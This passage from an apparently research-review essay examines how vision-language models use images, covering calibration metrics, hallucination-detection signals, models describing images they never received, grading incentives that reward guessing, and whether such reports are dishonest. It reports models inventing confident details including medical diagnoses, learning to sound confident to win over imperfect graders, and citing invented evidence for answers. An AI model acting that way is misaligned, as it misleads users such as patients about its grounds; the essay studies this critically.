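The criterion moved towards no on every test, while sensitivity changed little on most of them and fell on Winoground. Accuracy rose where the model had leaned towards yes and fell where it had been neutral or had leaned towards no. On these figures, attention to early tokens affects how readily the model answers yes much more than how well it distinguishes the pictures. NaturalBench questions with the options A and B support this reading, because better use of the image should have raised accuracy there too, but it rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

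The cause may be specific to a few models. The same change had inconsistent effects on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and in Qwen2-VL-7B it never improved accuracy by more than 0.5%.

### Larger models and smaller details

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The best evidence on size comes from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL gave the picture's colour in 75% of cases and the 72-billion-parameter version in 96%. When the larger model failed, its vectors still distinguished the altered picture from the ordinary one about as strongly as when it succeeded, but this result rests on only 39 pictures. Larger models thus seem to use colour more reliably, and their remaining errors don't seem to come from a loss of information.

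Control over the image may not improve in the same way. In all three model families that Li and colleagues tested, models followed instructions about a sentence better than instructions about a picture, and the gap was wider in the larger model. However, their largest model had only nine billion parameters.

Outside researchers can't patch or probe closed models such as GPT-5.2, so the evidence about them comes from their behaviour. GPT-5.2 did much better on the altered animals when only the prompt changed, so it had usable information about at least some of the legs it had first miscounted. For the 60% of pictures it still got wrong, the model may have lost the visual information, failed to use it, or been unable to count what it had registered.

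Li and colleagues chose properties that encoders capture well, so their results don't apply to small print, thin lines or faint textures. If a model misreads a serial number in the corner of a photograph, the encoder may well have lost the digits.

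## Confidence, and descriptions of images that were never supplied

Users can't examine a model's internal vectors, but they can ask how sure it is. If a model's confidence fell whenever it couldn't make out the picture, low confidence would warn users about answers based on text alone. Researchers usually judge confidence by its calibration, but that is the wrong test for this purpose because a model can be well calibrated without using the picture at all.

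### Perfect calibration without looking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To calculate the most common measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the answers into bins by confidence. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its share of the answers, n_b out of N:

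ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, so a low value means good calibration. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency in each bin and the overall frequency. It is high when the model's probabilities separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the test and equals q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases in which the statement is true.

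Suppose that 700 of 1,000 kitchen photographs show a chair, and three models estimate the probability of a chair in each photograph. The first always gives 70%. The second gives 90% for 750 photographs, 675 of which show a chair, and 10% for the other 250, 25 of which show one. The third sorts the photographs the same way but gives 100% and 0%.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
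|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always says 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Looks, says 90% or 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Looks, says 100% or 0% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first model, which ignores the image, has a perfect ECE because its confidence always equals the base rate. Its ECE is better than the third model's, even though the third model makes only a third as many mistakes. The Brier score correctly ranks the third model higher because it also accounts for resolution, which is zero for the first model.

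Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, makes the same point about language models that answer trivia questions without images, but the paper's example is less convincing than the principle. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a better ECE than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), while Mistral seemed better at separating right answers from wrong ones (dₐ of 1.97 against 1.39). However, Mistral's dₐ changed considerably with the choice of bins, and the area under the ROC curve, which was more stable, was higher for Llama (0.77 against 0.71).

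### Knowing which answers are right

High resolution doesn't prove that a model looked either, because general knowledge answers some questions better than others. Suppose a model has to name colours without seeing any pictures. Half of the questions are about bananas, for which "yellow" is right 95% of the time. The other half are about cars, for which "white" is right 30% of the time. If the model states 95% confidence for bananas and 30% for cars, it is perfectly calibrated. It also separates right answers from wrong ones well, since a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one in 85% of cases, counting ties as half.

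That 85% is the area under the confidence ROC curve, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary ROC curve for a yes-or-no test shows how well an observer separates present objects from absent ones. An observer can be bad at detecting objects but good at judging which of its answers are right. For example, someone looking at kitchens through drifting fog may often mistake stools for chairs but still know when the fog was thin enough to trust the answer.

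The confidence area tends to rise with sensitivity, because clear cases produce both right answers and high confidence. The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ to account for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. If an observer has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half its sensitivity.

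To find out whether confidence depends on the picture, a tester has to ask the same question about different pictures, as in a balanced pair.

### Confidence in single words

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven signals for detecting invented objects in captions. Six open models described 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, and each signal scored every object mentioned. Two of the signals measure ordinary token-level confidence. One is the probability of the word that names the object, and the other is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word.

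On average, word probability separated real objects from invented ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, and entropy with 0.72. The best signal, the amount of attention from the word to the image, reached 0.81. An object's position in the caption did almost as well, at 0.80, because models tend to invent objects late in a caption. That measure uses neither the picture nor the words.

The researchers then replaced every photograph with a plain grey image, kept the original captions and computed the signals again. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, word probability and entropy fell to chance or below. Internal confidence, which measures how well the image's vectors predict the object, also fell to chance or below. Two signals based on the similarity between image and text vectors fell to just above chance, while two based on attention hardly changed.

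The fall to chance is good evidence that word probabilities depend on the image. Real objects tended to get higher probabilities than invented ones with the photograph, but not with a grey image. Scores below chance also make sense if the text makes most of the invented objects likely, because those objects would then get the higher probabilities without the photograph.

The two attention signals mainly reflected where an object appeared in the description. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, its scores on both signals fell, and position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall. When they asked LLaVA to describe the least obvious objects first, both signals dropped to near chance.

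However, a model can be confident even when its confidence separates real objects from invented ones no better than chance. For example, it could give every word in the caption a probability of 99% with the grey image. The experiment shows where useful differences in confidence come from, but not that confidence falls when the picture is missing.

Word probability was also less useful in the three newer models (areas of 0.64 to 0.67) than in the three older ones (0.72 to 0.81). This may be partly because a program labelled the errors by matching words against lists of objects. When models invent fewer objects, the program's own mistakes make up a larger share of the errors it labels. Combining all the signals with position raised the area for LLaVA-1.5-13B from 0.83 to 0.89.

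Some errors show up only after the first few words of an answer. For *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) trained a small network to estimate an answer's reliability from the model's scores at each of the first ten tokens, then combined the estimates. On four older open models, the combined estimate beat a probe of the first token by 9.4 points of ROC area. It beat P(True), a method that shows the model its own answer and records the probability it gives to "true", by 12.1 points. Because the network learned from labelled answers, its success shows that token scores contain signs of error, but not that the models could have reported those errors themselves.

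Models' stated confidence may be less informative than their token probabilities. A 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, cited by Cacioli, found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in text-only language models.

### Changing confidence with a dial

Developers can change a model's confidence without changing what it perceives. They can do this by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides every token's score before the softmax step. For a yes-or-no question, this divides the decision margin by the same number. A margin of 4 gives "yes" a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 2. The margins stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

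A common way to improve calibration is to choose the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy. Good calibration after this adjustment is therefore not evidence that the model uses the picture better.

Temperature doesn't shift the criterion for yes-or-no answers either, provided the model always picks the more likely word, because changing the temperature doesn't change which word is more likely. If the model instead samples its answer from the probabilities, a higher temperature pushes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate towards 50%, which lowers the sensitivity of the answers.

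Cacioli tested whether temperature acts like a criterion when models give longer answers, using three text-only models and 168,000 trivia answers. The study used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens to separate each model's right answers from its wrong ones. In people, rewarding caution moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the models' criterion from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4, but it also increased sensitivity, raising the ROC area by 0.07 to 0.15.

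One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so the models hadn't become more knowledgeable. At a high temperature, a model picks unlikely words more often, and many of the resulting errors are probably easy to spot by their low probability. The experiment didn't involve images, but temperature also affects which words a model chooses for a caption, so changing it is unlikely to produce a pure criterion shift in captioning.

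### When the picture fades

Decision margins show more directly that these models become less confident as a picture gets worse. On the edited POPE photographs, the average margin fell from strongly favouring "yes" to about zero as the evidence disappeared. But Lan and colleagues also found that the margins became more spread out, so an average near zero can include confident answers in both directions.

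They then added "unknown" as a third possible answer. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy on the noisy pictures when it could only answer yes or no.

| Model | "Unknown", black picture | "Unknown", three quarters black | "Unknown", heavy noise | Accuracy, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 9% | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 5% | 81% | 60% |
| Molmo-7B | 0% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
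| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 0% | 1% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Six of the seven models never chose "unknown" for the completely black picture, but "no" is a sensible answer to it.

Noise is a better test because an object may be hidden in it. The two models that often chose "unknown" also had the lowest accuracy when they had to choose between yes and no, so their "unknown" answers seem to have reflected a real loss of information. The other five could still make out something, but they got 25% to 35% of the answers wrong and rarely chose "unknown".

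### Describing an image that isn't there

No confidence in a description of an image is justified if the model received no image. Asadi and colleagues call a description of a missing image a mirage when the model expresses no doubt. To measure how often mirages occur, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions (such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows) in 20 categories. They sent the questions with no image and no hint that one was missing.

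GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

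GPT-5 classified the replies, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A general answer that didn't describe any picture would have counted as a mirage, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. Models also detected the missing image more often in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces used for the test, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a message removed most of that advantage. Software that indicates an attachment but fails to deliver it could have the same effect.

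Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, and to give a final diagnosis. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The request for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged the lean towards disease, because it suggests that there is something to diagnose. People who send in a picture of a mole are also more likely than others to have a problem with it, so the lean may fairly reflect the text prior. It is still dangerous, because if an upload fails, the patient reads a guess about typical cases as a finding about their own skin.

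An invented description can also affect the rest of a conversation if the model later treats it as something the user supplied. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested a text-only version of this problem. Six open models worked through a list of word pairs in which either the user supplied the second word or the model made one up. Later, the models had to say where each word had come from.

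Without feedback, the six models correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. If "the user supplied it" counts as a yes, the hit rate is 76% and the false-alarm rate is 62%. The models could therefore barely tell the two sources apart (d′ of about 0.4) and leaned towards attributing words to the user (c of about −0.5), although averaging over the models makes these values rough. Their confidence ratings hardly depended on whether an answer was right.

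### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI reported a much lower rate for GPT-5 in the model's system card, a safety document published in August 2025. The test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The next system card to include such a test, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1. All GPT models in the table are the "thinking" versions.

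| Model | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Deceptive response | 87% |
| GPT-5 | Deceptive response | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Attempted answer, strict output rules | 34.3% |
| | Attempted answer, lenient output rules | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Attempted answer, strict output rules | 88.8% |
| | Attempted answer, lenient output rules | 54% |

Several differences could explain why GPT-5 did so well on this test while models did so badly on Phantom-0. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content, including questions about absent images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The test resembles that training, so the low rate may not carry over to other kinds of question. OpenAI also counted only responses that a classifier judged deceptive, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or actions, while Phantom-0 counts every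 reply that doesn't acknowledge the missing image or express doubt.

The scoring changed in a similar way between the 9% for GPT-5 and the 34% for GPT-5.1. An attempted answer isn't necessarily deceptive, so the two figures don't show that the newer model was worse.

The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is more informative, because OpenAI tested both in the same way. OpenAI attributes it partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to reply only with an integer. A model can't obey that instruction and also explain that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format. But even under lenient rules its rate was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, so strict formats don't fully explain the rise. Answers about missing images became more common even though OpenAI's estimate of deceptive responses in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6% over the same period.

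OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model would behave deceptively in conversations typical of real use, but it doesn't list a missing-image test among its safety evaluations. Missing images are presumably rare in typical conversations, so an increase in descriptions of images that were never supplied would be hard to notice. In a related result, the card reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations when information might be missing.

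### Two possible kinds of mirage

*Mirage Probes* proposes that descriptions of absent images have two causes. In the first, which the paper calls "textual biases", the model infers a likely answer from the question without representing an image. In the second, "spurious images", the model forms internal representations of false visual content and answers as if it had seen that content. Removing clues from a benchmark's text might prevent the first but not the second.

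The researchers looked for signs of this behaviour while the image was present. They collected questions about images, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each one four times, and ran every version with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer or needed to see the picture. When versions of the same question received different labels, the researchers paired a mirage-like answer with a non-mirage-like one, so both answers in a pair were about the same image and almost the same question.

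Probes were then trained to predict the label from the model's internal activity. On matched pairs from all the benchmarks combined, a simple linear probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair were right 92% and 77% of the time, and 97% and 96% on questions about radiology images. A classifier given only the text of the responses was less accurate than these probes, so the words alone don't explain their accuracy.

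The researchers found no such signal in the vision encoder. In matched pairs there could not be one, because the encoder processes the same image both times and doesn't receive the question. Any difference between the two cases must therefore arise in the language model.

The evidence for two separate causes is weaker than the evidence for a signal, and rests mainly on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on radiology questions, whose text gives few clues to the answer, and less well where the text often suggests it. The paper presents the division as a hypothesis and leaves causal tests to future work. The labels are also only a proxy for whether the model used the image.

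A more direct test would be to train a probe on real X-rays to recognise a fracture, for example, and then apply it while the model describes a fracture in an X-ray that doesn't exist. If the probe responded as it does to a real fracture, that would support the idea that the model forms a false internal picture.

### Why models answer anyway

Asadi and colleagues suspect the cause is training, which rewards the right words whether or not they depend on the image. If every training question about an image comes with that image, training never rewards the model for checking whether an image is there.

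Grading can make this worse. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission. GPT-5.1 got 44% of the MicroVQA questions right without the images, and would have scored zero if it had said each time that the image was missing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models reward guessing this way.

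Penalties for wrong answers change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points and an admission still earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Guessing then raises the expected score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 50%, and GPT-5.1's blind answers would have averaged −0.12 points per question. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

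OpenAI describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for successful attempts. Models may learn to sound confident even when their reasoning shows doubt, because convincing an imperfect grader earns a high reward.

### What reduces the behaviour

OpenAI's training on impossible tasks is the clearest attempt to change these incentives. The fall from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 suggests that it worked, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, lost much of the improvement, at least by a stricter measure.

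A simpler safeguard is ordinary software that checks whether a file has arrived before passing the question to the model. This would prevent most mirages caused by failed uploads. It wouldn't help if the file was blank or showed the wrong patient, or if the model received the right picture but didn't use it.

Asadi and colleagues propose a check that covers some of those cases. A supervising program sends the model the same question with the image, without it, and in different words, then checks for answers that don't change when the image is removed. In a companion study of systems that interpret heart images, such a program reduced the mirage rate to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy. The individual models still produced mirages, but the program caught them before they reached the user.

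The check can wrongly flag a correct report when expectation and picture agree. A model that counts the legs in a photograph of an ordinary dog will answer "four", but it may also answer "four" without the photograph. A program that looks only for unchanged answers would flag that correct report along with the invented ones. Comparing the probability of "four" with and without the photograph would help if the photograph raises it, but not if it was already close to 1.

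## What honest testimony about an image requires

A radiologist who tells a patient "Your scan shows no fracture" without opening the file has misled the patient, even if there is no fracture. The patient wanted to know what the scan shows, and got a guess based on how rarely such scans show one. Vision-language models sometimes do much the same. The case for calling their reports dishonest has three premises:

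1. "The image shows X" tells the listener that X is true, and also that the image is the speaker's ground, or reason, for saying so.
2. Models sometimes say this when the text prior produced the answer.
3. An honest speaker doesn't misstate its grounds.

If all three are right, such reports fall short of honesty even when they are true and the model's confidence is well calibrated.

### What "the image shows" tells a listener

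When asked how many legs a dog in an image has, someone can say, "Four, but I'm going by what dogs usually have," without contradiction, but "I can see four legs, but I'm going by what dogs usually have" comes close to contradicting itself. So phrases such as "I can see" and "the image shows" state what the answer is based on, while "four" alone at most implies it. Philosophers of language call such an implied message an implicature.

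Users may also take any answer as a best guess, however the model words it. Someone who asks for the height of a microwave in a photograph can't expect the model to read it off the picture. An exam prompt that requires the model to choose an option also invites guessing. The multiple-choice answers that models gave without images in the experiments by Asadi and colleagues are therefore not misleading in themselves, but the models' confident descriptions of missing images are.

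One way to tell what a user relied on is to imagine them learning that the upload had failed. The person who asked about the microwave might keep the estimate, but a person who asked whether a mole looked dangerous would discard the answer, which makes sense only if they had thought it was based on the photograph. So the objection works for some bare answers, but not for explicit claims to have seen something or for answers about a detail that only the picture could show.

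### When the image is the ground

The clearest cases of a model claiming a basis it lacks come from the Phantom-0 test, in which models described images that were absent. When a model does have an image, most of its answers draw on both the image and its expectations, so it is less obvious when "the image shows X" misstates what the answer is based on.

A reasonable test is whether the image by itself favours X. If it does, "the image shows X" is a fair report, even when expectation contributed more to the answer. If the image weakly favours the opposite and expectation outweighs it, X is still more likely, but "the image shows X" misstates the reason for believing it. The model could honestly say "X is probably true".

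A report about an animal's legs also misrepresents its basis if the model used the picture only to identify the species, because a listener will assume that the model looked at the legs.

There is good evidence that models make reports of all these kinds. How often they do so in ordinary use is much less certain, because most tests used pictures chosen or edited to conflict with expectations.

### Misstating grounds without meaning to

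People sometimes misstate their grounds in good faith. A witness who read in a newspaper what colour a car was may later remember seeing the colour. The witness is mistaken but not lying, because lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive. If models have no beliefs or intentions, they can't lie in this sense, and it isn't obvious that they can be dishonest either.

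In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose that an AI system lies, whether or not it intends to, when it makes a false statement that has been strongly selected for the system's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. To identify a lie, they suggest considering many similar situations in which the facts, or what the system had learned, were different. If the statement is a lie, what the system says across these situations will depend closely on what benefits it and hardly at all on the facts.

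The statement "I can see four legs" about a picture of a five-legged dog meets half of this definition, because it hardly changes with the number of legs in the picture. It is doubtful that the statement meets the other half, because a text prior comes largely from learning to predict text, which doesn't select statements for the model's benefit. Reinforcement learning might do so if graders reward confident descriptions whether or not the model used the image. To test this, a researcher would have to vary what the graders reward and see whether the model's reports change.

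For enforcement, Evans and colleagues prefer the easier standard of penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, whatever its reason for making them. Describing an image that never arrived is negligent on almost any reading, because simple software can check whether a file was received. Miscounting a dog's legs is less clearly negligent, because the standard depends on what current AI can do, and even the best model in the *CounterCount* experiment got about a third of the altered pictures wrong.

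Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says (almost) only what is true. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because testers can check it without establishing what a system believes. They also worry that training could lead an honest system to believe convenient falsehoods. An honest system could also hold false beliefs about images. *Mirage Probes* suggests that some models form internal representations of things that no image showed. If so, a model that describes a fracture in an X-ray it was never given may be accurately reporting its own internal state, which would make it honest but mistaken.

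A truthfulness standard also has a gap. If a model says "I can see four legs" about an ordinary dog, the statement meets the standard even if the model ignored the picture, unless the evaluator treats "I can see" as a separate claim that can be false. The evaluator can test that claim by removing or editing the image, without knowing what the model believes. The answer "four" would still meet the standard, because it is true and makes no claim about seeing. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that goal too vague for a first standard.

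They also give an example similar to the case of models that register an extra leg and still answer "four". A company's spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, even though the spokesperson hasn't. Judging the honesty of the whole system avoids having to decide which part "believed" what.

### Indifference to the truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or honest mistakes. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a bullshitter tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to, but unlike a liar he need not misrepresent the facts or what he believes about them.

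Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and argue more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind.

Frankfurt's idea fits descriptions of missing images well. A radiologist who never opened the file may be right about a fracture, but is only pretending to read the scan. Similarly, a model that describes an X-ray it never received presents a guess as a reading.

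The post *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's partial answer is that something that can't care about anything doesn't care about truth. They concede that this is also true of a rock, but think ChatGPT differs because it produces text that looks like assertions.

A stronger objection is that predicting what people write requires keeping track of what is true and what the writer believes. A system trained to predict text could therefore come to represent the truth quite well. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that a bullshitter can be indifferent to the truth and still be right more often than chance, because plausible statements are often true.

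A tester can check whether a model is indifferent to a picture by replacing an object in it and keeping everything else, including the question, the same. An indifferent model would say "yes" equally often whether or not the object was there. Qwen3-VL-8B said yes far less often after Lan and colleagues replaced the object in the photograph, and plausible wording can't explain that difference. Indifference therefore describes some reports well, such as those about missing images, but not everything that vision-language models say about pictures.

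Hicks, Humphries and Slater also reject the word "hallucination", arguing that language models don't perceive anything and so can't misperceive. This argument is less convincing for models that take images as input, because a model that mistakes a dog's tail for a leg has misread something in the picture.

### Judging the statement instead of the speaker

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that learning from testimony depends much more on whether the speaker's statement is reliable than on whether the speaker believes it. In one of her examples, a teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils can learn the facts from her even though she doesn't believe them.

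On this account, a model without beliefs could still be a source of knowledge. However, a statement can be reliable without depending on the image. The text-only model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA would count as reliable on those questions, even though it answered without seeing the images. In a given population, "this patient probably has the finding" may therefore be reliable even when "this X-ray shows the finding" is not.

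Lackey's approach avoids the dispute over whether a model can intend to deceive, because it treats the statement as faulty for giving the listener less information about the picture than it seems to.

### What a report is worth to a listener

A listener who knows a model's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F can calculate how much its report should change their mind. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × H/F

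The ratio H/F is the report's value as evidence. If H equals F, the listener learns nothing, however often the model turns out to be right. The results of Lan and colleagues for present, absent and replaced objects show how much the value of a "yes" can vary for the same model:

| Model and comparison | H | F | H/F | Belief after "yes", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary questions | 92% | 4% | 23 | 96% |
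| LLaVA-1.5-7B, object replaced | 97% | 63% | 1.5 | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary questions | 95% | 1.3% | 73 | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, object replaced | 99% | 34% | 2.9 | 74% |

A model's report that a dog has four legs can provide almost no evidence that it does. GPT-5.2 gave the usual number for 94.1% of the altered animals. Even if it was always right about ordinary animals, it was at most 1.06 times as likely to give the usual number when that was correct as when it was wrong (H/F = 1/0.941). A listener who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the dog has four legs would move only to 105 to 1 after hearing the report.

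Robert Nozick proposed a related condition for knowledge, that a person who knows X wouldn't have believed it if X had been false. Applied to testimony, the condition is that the speaker wouldn't have said X if X had been false. The false-alarm rate F measures how often a speaker violates it. Philosophers call this condition "sensitivity", but it differs from d′, which also depends on H. A model that never says "X" meets the condition but can't help anyone find out whether X is true.

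Nozick's condition also concerns what would happen in the most similar situation in which X is false. For a baseball glove, that is the same field without the glove. The edited photographs come closer to this situation than the ordinary questions do, since those average over kitchens, beaches and streets. For LLaVA, the relevant false-alarm rate is therefore nearer to 63% than to 4%. A listener who already knows that the photograph shows a baseball game also needs the higher figure, because an answer based only on the scene would give them no new information.

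The strength of a "yes" as evidence also depends on the criterion. For a model with a d′ of 2, H/F is about 5 with a neutral criterion and about 22 with a criterion (c) of 1. The stricter criterion makes a "yes" about four times as strong as evidence that the object is there, but the model then misses half of the objects that are present, compared with 16% under the neutral criterion.

### Counting the same expectation twice

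A calibrated model can mislead a listener who misunderstands where its confidence comes from. Suppose a patient's history makes some finding likely by 9 to 1, or 90%. The scan favours its absence by 3 to 1. A model that combines the two correctly gets

9 × 1/3 = 3, or 3 to 1 for the finding

and reports "present, 75%".

A doctor who has read the same history also starts at 9 to 1. If the doctor takes "present, 75%" as a fresh observation that favours the finding by 3 to 1, the result is

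9 × 3 = 27, or 27 to 1 for the finding

which is 96%. The scan should have lowered the doctor's confidence from 90% to 75%, and the report raised it instead. The doctor has counted the patient's history twice, once directly and once inside the model's answer. Consulting a second model that used the same history and the same scan, and treating its 75% as another fresh observation, would bring the doctor to 81 to 1, or 99%.

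If the doctor knows that the model started from the same odds, the correction is simple. The doctor can adopt the 75% as it stands, or divide the model's odds by the prior odds to recover what the scan contributed:

3 / 9 = 1/3, or 3 to 1 against

A doctor with different information needs this second method. For example, if an earlier test had lowered the odds to even, the scan would lower them further to 1 to 3, or 25%, assuming the test and the scan are independent. Adopting the model's 75% would then be as wrong as counting the history twice.

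A bare "present" is harder to interpret. When a model's answers already reflect the listener's expectation, the answers that go against it carry most of the information. Suppose the model gets a d′ of 2 from the scans, combines this evidence perfectly with the 9-to-1 expectation, and outputs "present" whenever the finding is more likely than not. Its best criterion is about −1.1, which gives a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 54%. A "present" is then only 1.8 times as likely when the finding is there as when it isn't, so it should raise the doctor's confidence from 90% to just 94%. An "absent" should lower it to 26%.

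### What a better report would contain

The listener therefore needs to know what the image adds, separately from what was likely beforehand. For the patient above, a model could say: "This finding is common with such a history. The scan itself gives weak evidence against it. Overall, it's still more likely than not." A doctor with a different estimate of how common the finding is could then combine that estimate with the evidence from the scan.

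If the image is missing or unreadable, the model's report should begin by saying so. A guess can still be useful afterwards, as long as the model labels it as one: "I didn't receive the scan. With this history, the finding would be likely, but I can't tell you whether your scan shows it."

If token probabilities are available, software around the model could estimate the image's contribution by comparing the log-odds with and without the image, as Ma and colleagues do in their tests. This would double the number of runs and measure the effect of the whole image rather than the detail in question.

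Longer reports have drawbacks too. A person who asks for the colour of a car doesn't want a paragraph about how common white cars are, and a program that expects a single number can't use a paragraph. A short answer is enough when the picture is clear and the model's expectation is weak. An extra sentence about the expectation is useful when the answer was based on it, or when it conflicts with the picture.

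Adding the same warning to every answer would not help. A warning, like a report, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. If "I may be relying on general knowledge" follows every answer, both rates are 100% and the listener can't use the warning to decide which answers to doubt. Numbers can also confuse, even when they are exact. A patient who reads "3 to 1 against" without the expectation of 9 to 1 in favor may conclude that the finding is unlikely.

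### Can a model say what it relied on?

All of this assumes that the model accurately reports what its claims are based on. A model could learn to write "the scan itself gives weak evidence" as easily as "the scan shows a fracture", without either sentence depending on the scan.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2024 test of GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. They gave it 29 cases with a short patient history and brain or spine scans. For each case, they asked it to choose one of four diagnoses, explain the choice and state what percentage of the decision came from the images and what percentage from the text.

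GPT-4V got 22 of the 29 cases right. On average, it attributed 66% of its decisions to the images and 34% to the text. The image share averaged 62.8% when GPT-4V was right and 76.7% when it was wrong, and was at least 70% in all seven wrong cases.

Sussan and colleagues suggest that relying too much on the images may have caused the errors, but they warn that the percentages may be after-the-fact rationalisations. They didn't run the cases without the images or without the text, so there is nothing to compare the percentages with. Even if the percentages are accurate, the histories in the harder cases may have contained fewer clues, which would increase both reliance on the images and errors.

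The explanations provide clearer evidence, because a reader can check them against the scans. Some of them cited features that weren't in the images, put findings in the wrong place or gave invented measurements. Those explanations gave false reasons for the model's answers, however the model had produced them.

The percentages also seem to depend on the setting. Sussan and colleagues cite an earlier study of general case reports in which GPT-4V attributed only 30% of its decisions to images. They suggest the difference may come from their prompt, which told the model to consider the images, or from the importance of scans in neuroradiology.

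A percentage is also a poor way to describe the grounds for a conclusion, because it doesn't show whether the evidence counted for or against it. In the example with the 9-to-1 expectation, the history contributes +2.2 to the log-odds and the scan −1.1. A model could truthfully attribute a third of the combined magnitude to the scan, and the listener still wouldn't know that the scan had counted against the diagnosis.

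Self-reports might still be useful as a warning sign. If reports of heavy reliance on images reliably accompanied wrong answers, a hospital could use those reports to select cases for review, even if they misdescribed how the model worked. Seven errors are far too few to establish that pattern, and the model tested is now more than two years old.

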